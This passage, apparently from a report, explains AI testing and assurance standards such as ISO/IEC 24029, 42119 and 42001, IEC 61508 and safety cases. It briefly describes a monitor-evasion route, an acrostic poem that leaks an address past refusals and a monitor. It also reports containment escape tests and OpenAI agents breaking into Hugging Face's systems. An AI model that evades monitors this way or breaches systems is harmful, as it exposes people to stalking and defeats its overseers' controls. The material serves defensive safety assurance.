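|---|---|---|
| Zero draft | NIST, after public comment | The topic, the scope and the text |
| Submission to INCITS/AI | The US committee | What it submits and when |
| Proposal to SC 42 | The member countries, by vote | Nothing beyond its say in the US position |
| Drafting and further votes | Experts, then the member countries | Nothing beyond its own comments |

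After submission, NIST expects to have no more influence than a typical contributor to a national committee, and it doesn't plan to maintain the document. SC 42 could change the definitions, narrow the scope or decline the project. NIST expects that its zero drafts will probably still change.

A draft International Standard passes if at least two thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 30 participating countries and no others vote, eight votes against would block it. ISO and IEC also publish Technical Specifications, for subjects where the methods are still developing, and Technical Reports, which contain information but no requirements. In all their standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

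Because NIST is aiming for an ISO/IEC standard, it modelled its outline on two existing ones where it could: ISO/IEC 42001, which covers the management of AI within an organisation, and ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-1, which introduces the concepts of software testing. Like most ISO/IEC standards, the outline opens with scope, references and definitions. The references can include only existing ISO documents, not NIST's own guidance on benchmarks. ISO's rules also don't allow explanations in the definitions, so a long clause on concepts follows, much as in a testing standard. The next clause resembles a management standard. It will advise organisations on setting requirements, funding the work, keeping assessors independent and improving their processes, though a company could do all of this well and still choose a weak test.

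### Proofs about neural networks

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers robustness, which here means a system's ability to keep performing well when conditions change. Part 1, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 (2021), is a background report on existing methods. Part 2, ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), covers formal methods, and part 3 covers statistical ones. According to the introduction to part 2, statistics can demonstrate that a system keeps performing under varying conditions, but proving it takes some form of formal analysis.

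Part 2, which ISO/IEC published in August 2023, describes three steps.

1. Write a mathematical model that captures everything the system can do.
2. Define the requirement mathematically.
3. Use a formal method, such as a solver, to get a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

The user also has to define the domain, the set of possible inputs, through clear attributes. For a face detector, these might include a minimum size of 40 by 40 pixels and a minimum visible share of the face. To prove that a network still works when its inputs are noisy, the user must state a stability property, for example that the label stays the same. The statement must give at least the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the expected property, and it must cover the whole domain, not just the examples in a validation set.

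These requirements are useful to a buyer because they let her see what a supplier means by "verified". ISO/IEC 24029-2 also allows two networks to be compared on stability only if they perform the same task and their proofs have the same domain and objective. A buyer therefore couldn't rank two image classifiers on stability if one supplier had verified its classifier for rotations of up to 5 degrees and the other for changes in brightness.

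According to its introduction, formal methods can have trouble with scale but still apply to all types of neural network. This is true only in that methods exist for each type, since the networks in the 2026 verification competition were all far smaller than a large language model.

Fink and colleagues describe the workflow that ISO/IEC 24029 and two related documents recommend for writing the property to be verified. A safety engineer states a requirement after a risk analysis, a control engineer turns it into a concrete limit, and a specialist in formal methods writes it in a form that a verifier can read. They often have to repeat these steps several times. One question about a cooling tower at CERN was whether its network could ever choose a fan speed within a certain range. To answer it, the verifier has to check the opposite claim, that the speed always stays outside the range. A counterexample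 means the network can choose a speed in the desired range, so a report that listed only "counterexample found" would be easy to misread.

### Statistical tests of robustness

Part 3 is newer. ISO/IEC registered it as a draft International Standard in December 2025 and by June 2026 listed it as a final draft awaiting formal approval. This account follows the December text, ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 (2025), and the final wording may differ.

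The user must first document the system's intended domain and decide whether the test concerns unusual conditions inside that domain or conditions outside it. For a German speech recogniser, background noise is inside the domain and Austrian German is outside. A change in the mix of familiar inputs is also a robustness concern, such as when a recogniser designed for equal numbers of men and women is used where 80% of speakers are men.

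The user must then set a threshold before the assessment and justify it. The draft contains no general threshold, because the right value depends on the task and the context. There are three main ways to decide whether the system meets it:

- measure how far performance drops under the new conditions,
- count how often the system fails a specific test, such as keeping the same answer when two neighbouring letters change places,
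- estimate the probability that the system violates the property, for example with the splitting methods that reach rare failures in stages.

The tests must cover each kind of disturbance separately where possible, as well as meaningful combinations. The user must document where the data came from and how any program selected or altered it. The draft also recommends a statistical check if deployment changes the number format or the surrounding software, since rounding can affect robustness. After launch, the user must collect new data and repeat the assessment with the same thresholds, at intervals that depend on the risk.

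Suppose the telephone company's request-forwarding model may lose at most 2 percentage points of accuracy when customers make typing errors. In a test of 500 requests, each tried with and without typing errors, the model gets 20 wrong only with the errors and 15 wrong only without them. The measured drop is 1 point, so the model passes. But the 95% interval for the drop is 1 ± 2.3 points, so the true drop may well be more than 2 points.

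The model passes because the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 compares the threshold with the measured value, not with an upper confidence limit. The same problem affects failure rates. A system that is tested only 20 times and passes every time has a measured failure rate of zero, which meets any threshold. The requirements for representative data and wide coverage should discourage such a small test, but the draft sets no minimum sample size or confidence level.

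Some of the suggested measures are weak evidence on their own. One treats low entropy as a sign of robustness. Entropy is low when the model puts most of its probability on one answer, so a model that forwarded every request to the billing department with complete confidence would score perfectly. The draft recommends two other kinds of measure, but only for comparing networks. One uses extreme-value theory to estimate the smallest change that would alter a network's decision.

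| | Formal methods (part 2) | Statistical methods (draft of part 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Specify | The inputs, the outputs and a mathematical property | The domain, the disturbances and a threshold |
| Do | Apply a formal method to a model of the network | Measure the network on representative data |
| Result | Proof, counterexample or inconclusive | A drop, failure rate or probability to compare with the threshold |
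| Report | Which inputs, outputs and property the result covers | The threshold, the data and the reasons for choosing them |

The draft acknowledges that methods for estimating the probability of a violation are not sound, so they may pass a network that violates the property for some inputs. It adds that these methods can explore the entire input space. This should be read to mean that they can sample from anywhere in the space, since no test can try every point of a large one.

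### Standards for testing AI systems

The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers AI systems in general. Its overview, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 (2025), explains how to apply the 29119 software testing standards to AI. Those standards define test processes, test documents and test design techniques. The overview adds tests specific to AI, including checks of data quality and of the model. It takes a risk-based approach, so the tester first identifies what could go wrong and then chooses tests to match. The telephone company, for example, should test far more for leaks of personal data than for clumsy greetings.

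Another part covers "verification and validation analysis", which consists of formal methods, simulation and evaluation. Countries voted on a final draft, ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3 (2025), between July and September 2025, but it went back to the committee in October instead of going straight to publication.

This draft treats evaluation and testing as separate but complementary, whereas NIST regards testing as one method of evaluation. NIST's outline therefore classifies an ordinary benchmark, which scores a system's answers to a fixed set of questions, as testing, while the draft classifies benchmarking as evaluation. NIST wants its definitions to match those of ISO and IEC as closely as possible, so either its terms or theirs may have to change.

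The draft recognises that formally verifying deep networks is computationally hard and that methods have to trade precision for scale. It says stronger methods generally need more expertise, which a company should consider before it asks for a proof. It recommends simulation particularly for machines such as autonomous vehicles, because developers can create dangerous situations without endangering anyone. The results depend on how closely the simulator matches real road conditions.

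If a solver can neither prove nor disprove a property, the draft ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3 suggests strengthening the conditions on the inputs, the outputs or both, and trying again. With stricter conditions on the inputs, the proof covers fewer inputs. Suppose a solver can't settle a property for a robot moving at up to 3 metres per second but proves it for speeds up to 2. The proof is valid, but it doesn't support the developers' original claim, so they should report the lower speed.

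Two other parts are at an earlier stage. In April 2025, ISO/IEC registered a project on red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. The planned guidance, TS 42119-7, will cover risks, types of attack, and how to plan and carry out an assessment. ISO/IEC is also developing TS 42119-8, which builds partly on TS 42119-7 and covers the quality and safety of generative systems that answer written prompts with text.

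The draft of 24029-3 refers users to ISO/IEC TS 4213 for measuring how accurate a system is. The 2022 edition covers classification, in which a model assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. The choice of measure can matter more than the size of the test. Suppose 10 of 10,000 replies contain a leak, and a leak detector flags none of them. Its accuracy is 99.9%, but its recall, the share of leaks that it finds, is zero. Shared definitions stop a supplier from advertising accuracy as if it were recall, but they don't specify how much recall a buyer needs.

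### What a certificate covers

When companies refer to an AI certificate, they usually mean certification to ISO/IEC 42001 rather than to any of these documents. That standard, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation controls its work, including how it assesses risks, reviews results and corrects mistakes.

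An auditor could ask the supplier how it decides whether a new version is ready, then look for records showing that staff followed the procedure. If the procedure calls for 2,000 trial conversations, the auditor can check that they took place. But ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum leak rate, and the auditor doesn't measure how often the assistant leaks. A certified supplier could release an assistant that leaks in 1% of conversations if its own criteria allowed that rate or its tests were too weak to detect it.

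Certification involves several organisations with different tasks. The ISO/IEC 17000 family contains the vocabulary and rules for this work, which is called conformity assessment.

| What needs checking | Who checks it | Against what |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's management of AI | A certification body | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| The certification body | An accreditation body, such as UKAS in the UK | ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006 |
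| The assistant's measured behaviour | A testing laboratory | An agreed test method |
| The laboratory's competence | An accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17025 |
| The assistant as a product | A product certification body | Requirements for that product |

ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to certifiers of every kind of management system. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for certifiers of AI management systems, for instance on auditor competence. These requirements make a certificate more trustworthy as evidence about the supplier's management, but the certificate still doesn't cover the model.

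A certificate for the organisation can still complement test results. A laboratory report covers one version of the assistant on the day of the test, while a working management system makes it more likely that the supplier will test the next version too. The telephone company could ask for both. It should also check the certificate's scope, which may include only one of the supplier's offices or product lines.

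Users of ISO/IEC 24029-3 choose the threshold themselves, so a claim that a system is "robust according to ISO/IEC 24029-3" means little unless the supplier also discloses the threshold, the disturbances and the data.

### Language models and agents

Most of the detailed methods in these documents suit systems with a small set of possible answers. An image classifier chooses a label such as "car" or "airplane", so a tester or a verifier can easily determine whether a changed photograph gets the same label. ISO/IEC 24029-2 also covers language, and gives maximum sentence length as an attribute that can limit the domain. But this limit only makes the number of texts finite, and there are still far too many to check one by one.

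Part 2 also notes that a stability criterion relies on prior knowledge of the expected output. The question "Why did my bill go up?" has many good answers, and a language model may word its answer differently each time it is asked. A test that required identical text would fail the assistant for harmless variation. The tester could instead check that every reply gives the same amount and reason, but the program or person extracting these from the text may make mistakes.

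| Document | What it needs | Possible use for the telephone company |
|---|---|---|
| 24029-2 | A limited set of inputs and a known right output | At most, a small classifier that filters messages |
| 24029-3 (draft) | A way to score or compare outputs | Testing whether typing errors change the assistant's answers |
| TS 4213 | Fixed classes | Measuring how well a model forwards requests to 40 departments |
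| TS 42119-2 | A list of risks | Planning and documenting tests of the whole system |
| TS 42119-7 (in progress) | People who attack the system | Preparing for the man with the script |
| TS 42119-8 (in progress) | Written prompts and replies | Assessing the assistant's ordinary answers |

The distinction depends on the task as well as the model. A large language model that only chooses among 40 departments is a classifier under TS 4213, regardless of its size.

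For agents, the most relevant idea in the robustness series is reachability, which concerns whether a system can reach certain states through a series of actions. One example is whether the assistant could ever pay the same refund twice. The draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 warns that statistical tests may miss some of the sequences that lead to such a state, and that it is hard to estimate how probable the missed ones are. It recommends statistical testing only if the output space is small enough and the tester tries enough sequences. An assistant that writes free text and uses several tools does not meet that condition. A tester who looked only at refund requests would have a much smaller space to explore, but would learn nothing about the rest of the assistant's behaviour.

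None of these documents singles out language-model agents in its scope. The testing overview and the red-teaming guidance are broad enough to include them, but their advice is less specific as a result.

### Standardising methods that keep changing

NIST reports that contributors to its work want AI standards soon, partly to meet urgent needs and partly to stop different sets of rules from developing side by side. Common definitions alone would help a buyer comparing three offers in which "verification" means different things. Contributors also want a wider range of people to take part. Anyone can read a zero draft for free and comment by email, whereas ISO/IEC charges 159 Swiss francs for the 34 pages of TS 42119-2.

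The strongest reason for caution is that a standard can remain in force after its methods become outdated. OpenAI advised against using SWE-bench Verified within about two years of publishing it. A standard that had required the benchmark would have obliged suppliers to keep reporting scores that OpenAI no longer trusted, at least until the next revision. Revisions take time because many countries have to agree. By July 2026, NIST's attempt to speed up the process had not got beyond an outline for TEVV.

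NIST's approach is to standardise the framework but not the methods. This should keep the main text useful for longer, but it lets a supplier comply while using a poor method. Technical Specifications are another compromise, since they let people use a text and find its faults before it becomes an International Standard.

Some methods are stable, though. The Clopper–Pearson interval is over 90 years old and works for any system that testers can run on independent samples. ISO and IEC could already require anyone who reports a failure rate to state the number of tests and an upper confidence limit, and to compare that limit with the threshold.

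## How much evidence should a given risk require?

The telephone company could require a leak rate of at most 1 in 10,000 conversations, or at most 1 in a million. Engineers who build industrial controls and railway signals choose such limits by deciding how much harm is tolerable, then calculating how often the equipment could fail without causing more than that.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems that protect people from dangerous equipment. It sets four safety integrity levels. For a safety function that operates continuously, each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour.

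| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free running needed to demonstrate the upper limit, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 340 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years |

Suppose a dangerous failure of a crane's controller kills somebody one time in ten, and the operator tolerates one death in 100,000 years of running. The controller may then fail dangerously once in 10,000 years, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour, which requires level 3. If every such failure killed somebody, the operator would need level 4. Stopping the crane for no reason doesn't count towards the limit, because that failure is safe.

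The last column of the table shows why tests alone can't support the higher levels. Engineers can still estimate how often hardware wears out from failure records for its components. The ILO Encyclopaedia distinguishes these random hardware failures from systematic faults, such as a mistake in the specification or the design. A systematic fault causes a failure whenever the conditions that trigger it occur, and a backup running the same program fails at the same moment.

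Ladkin (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, writes that IEC 61508 deliberately assigns no probability to systematic failures, and calls the subject controversial. Instead, the standard grades a component's "systematic capability", the highest integrity level it is suitable for. Developers earn a higher grade by using more of the listed techniques for specifying, designing and checking the component. The standard recommends formal methods most strongly at level 4.

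These techniques should prevent many faults, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from them, so a team that has followed all the advice for level 3 has not shown that its software fails less than once in 10 million hours.

### Applying the levels to AI

The techniques in IEC 61508 are designed for programs whose logic people write from a specification and can review. People can't write or review the parameters of a large neural network in this way. The 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity levels 2 to 4. Fink and colleagues point out that IEC 61511, the related standard for chemical plants and similar industries, doesn't cover the use of neural networks in safety systems.

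ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, divides AI technology into three classes:

- Class I: developers can apply the existing safety standards.
- Class II: the existing standards are not enough, but known additional methods can fill the gap.
- Class III: no known set of methods reduces the risk sufficiently.

The report also considers how the system uses AI. A model might carry out a safety function itself, affect how often a safety function has to act, or be isolated so that it can't affect safety. The report gives no accepted way for Class III technology to carry out a safety function, so in practice it should be used where other safeguards keep it from causing harm.

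A large language model would probably fall into Class III for most safety functions. The telephone company could still let such a model request refunds, because the short program that enforces the daily limit performs the safety function. The company would have to ensure that the model can't change that program.

The planned successor to TR 5469, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add requirements. For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) supplements the existing safety standards. It covers hardware failures, systematic faults, and cases in which the AI works as built but its output isn't good enough, such as when it overlooks a pedestrian in unusual clothing. Manufacturers have to define the conditions in which the AI will operate and argue that it is safe enough under those conditions. The document gives no specific guidance on AI tools that help engineers develop a vehicle.

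Fink and colleagues report that TR 5469 and ISO/PAS 8800 recommend formal methods for high-risk systems. That advice is practical for a small controller, but for a large model it is mostly a reason to keep the model out of the safety function.

### One small safety case

No single kind of evidence covers a whole AI system, so developers need a way to combine several. Many safety-critical industries use a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument divides a top claim into smaller claims, each with its own evidence and assumptions.

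Suppose a man tries to get his former partner's new address from a telephone company's assistant, using either his own account or hers with a stolen password. The company's top claim is that at most 1 in 10,000 attempts by impostors like him to get an address succeeds, and it has three pieces of evidence for this claim.

| Claim | Evidence | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The software fetches records only from the account logged in | Proof | The program in service is the one in the proof, and the model has no other source of addresses |
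| When someone in her account asks for the address, the assistant fails to refuse at most 1 time in 1,000 | 3,000 test requests, all refused (95% confidence) | Real impostors ask in the same ways as the testers |
| A monitor blocks at least 99% of replies that contain an address | 300 replies with planted addresses, all blocked (95% confidence) | Real disclosures look like the planted ones |

If the proof's assumptions hold, his own account is useless to him. In her account, he has to get past both the model and the monitor. Multiplying 1/1,000 by 1/100 gives a success rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than the top claim requires. But the correct calculation is

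P(address gets out) = P(refusal fails) × P(monitor misses it, given that refusal failed)

The company hasn't measured the last term. Suppose the man asks for a poem whose lines begin with the letters of the street name. The model may not treat this as a request for an address, and the monitor may not detect the address in the poem. If the monitor misses every such disclosure, the evidence supports a limit of only 1 in 1,000, which is ten times worse than the top claim.

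The claim requires the monitor to block at least 90% of the replies that get past the model's refusals. The 3,000 test requests produced no such replies, so they did not measure this. The company could make an unsafe copy of the model and collect 30 disclosures from it. If the monitor blocked all 30, its miss rate would be at most 9.5% with 95% confidence, but only for disclosures like the unsafe copy's.

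The most important assumption is that real impostors resemble the testers, since both statistical claims depend on it. Real use often produces surprises. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused access to a model after limited internal use on long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the existing evaluations had missed. The proof doesn't assume that impostors resemble the testers, so even if the man finds a request that always works, he can get only the address in the account he has entered.

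### Why confidence does not simply multiply

Each of the two statistical bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong because of sampling error, so both hold with at least 90% confidence. This confidence level does not account for the possibility that the assumptions are wrong.

Suppose a reviewer is 80% sure of each claim once she takes the assumptions into account. Multiplying gives 64%, but that treats her doubts as independent. If both doubts are really about whether the testers resemble impostors, the two claims are true or false together, and she should be 80% sure of the pair. If the claims could fail only in different circumstances, she should be 60% sure. For n claims with confidences c₁ to cₙ, the limits are

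c₁ + … + cₙ − (n − 1) ≤ confidence that all are true ≤ the smallest cᵢ

(A negative lower limit counts as zero.) Even if all the claims are true, the top claim may be false because the argument has left out a route to failure, and no calculation from the listed claims can account for that route. For example, the assistant might email a copy of the chat with the delivery address at the bottom.

A monitoring claim may also concern speed. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes OpenAI's aim to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring raises a concern about a model. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That could limit a long attack, but it would be too slow to keep an address from being disclosed,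 and no alert is issued if the monitor detects nothing.

### Safety cases before training

A developer may need a safety case before a model reaches any customer, because a model can cause harm during training. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said developers should be required to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI treats that as a long-term goal. It acknowledges that it is difficult to make the argument as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges as models become more capable.

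The documentation would cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜) describes how the review would work. A team member who didn't write the safety case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

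The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of the model inside or outside the company. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and also reviewed its safeguards before each stage of deployment. OpenAI uses several layers of protection, so that others can help if one fails, and judges them in combination. As with the refusals and the monitor, a second layer's value depends on how often it works when the first has failed. OpenAI tests containment by having teams of its strongest models try to escape, which gives good evidence about whether containment holds against the attacks those models can find.

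The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the proposal but doubts that meeting every guideline would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries that a list of risks may omit the one that matters. He would also count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even if a safeguard prevented it. This is useful because a record of only successful attempts would not show how often the last safeguard had to stop one.

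Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance, criticise how AI alignment researchers build safety cases and propose rethinking the foundations. Safety cases have also failed in older industries. A British Nimrod military aircraft had a safety case, but it caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people preparing the case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A dissent report is a sensible precaution against such assumptions, but its author would still work for the company that wants to continue training.

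### What laws require

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants, to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Providers must test each system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to its purpose, and its instructions for use must state its accuracy levels and the metrics used. The Act therefore calls for numerical thresholds but leaves the provider to choose them, and it sets no general failure rate or confidence level. The telephone company's assistant would probably not count as high-risk.

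Harmonised standards are meant to make these requirements more specific. Once the European Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in 2023, but they missed the original deadline of April 2025. The first draft to go out for public comment, in October 2025, was on quality management.

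The missing standards were one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved the date for uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to December 2027, and the date for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. The standards bodies have more time, but they still have to decide whether the standard on robustness should contain a numerical limit.

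Rules for the most capable models focus on how developers manage risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses "systemic" risks under both the AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The California law defines a catastrophic risk partly by harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident, but it doesn't set a maximum probability for such an incident.

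Illinois will require audits from 2028. An auditor can find that a developer ignored its own safety plan, which may not be clear from published documents alone. But checking that staff followed a plan doesn't measure how often the model fails, and neither does certification to ISO/IEC 42001.

### Numbers and false precision

Without a numerical limit, a supplier can call almost any result "appropriate". A limit fixed in advance lets a buyer compare suppliers and reject one whose evidence is too weak. It also shows how much harm is being accepted, which is part of the case for the regulatory proposal based on RoMA. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI's hope that standards will create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". Such definitions would help, but two suppliers could use the same ones and still choose very different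 limits.

Opponents of numerical limits can point out that the evidence may not justify the number. If a law allowed one serious failure in a billion conversations, hardly any supplier could show by testing that its system met the limit. Suppliers would have to calculate a failure rate from assumptions about rare failures, and the result would look exact even if those assumptions were wrong. A limit on the average failure rate also does little to protect against an attacker who finds a request that always causes a failure.

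A threshold can also measure the wrong thing. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports a proposal from OpenAI that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to exceed an agreed level of capability. OpenAI would base the levels on perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

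perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. But OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published scores, because they come from its internal code.

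These objections are strong against a single universal limit or a rate too low to test, but weaker against a limit for a narrow use in which people can recognise and count failures. IEC 61508 already makes a similar distinction, setting numerical targets for random hardware failures and requiring certain methods for systematic faults. For an AI system, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate, under a stated distribution of inputs, should meet the numerical limit. The supplier would need separate evidence about attackers.

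The telephone company can derive its own limit from

highest acceptable failure rate = tolerable harm / (number of uses × harm per failure)

Suppose a company's AI system has 1.5 million conversations a month. The company tolerates £5,000 of harm from leaks a month and estimates the average harm of a leak at £500. It can therefore accept ten leaks a month, or 1 in 150,000 conversations, and would need about 450,000 test conversations without a leak to demonstrate that rate. If keeping addresses and account numbers away from the model reduced the average harm to £50, the company could accept a leak in 1 in 15,000 conversations, and about 45,000 test conversations without a leak would be enough.
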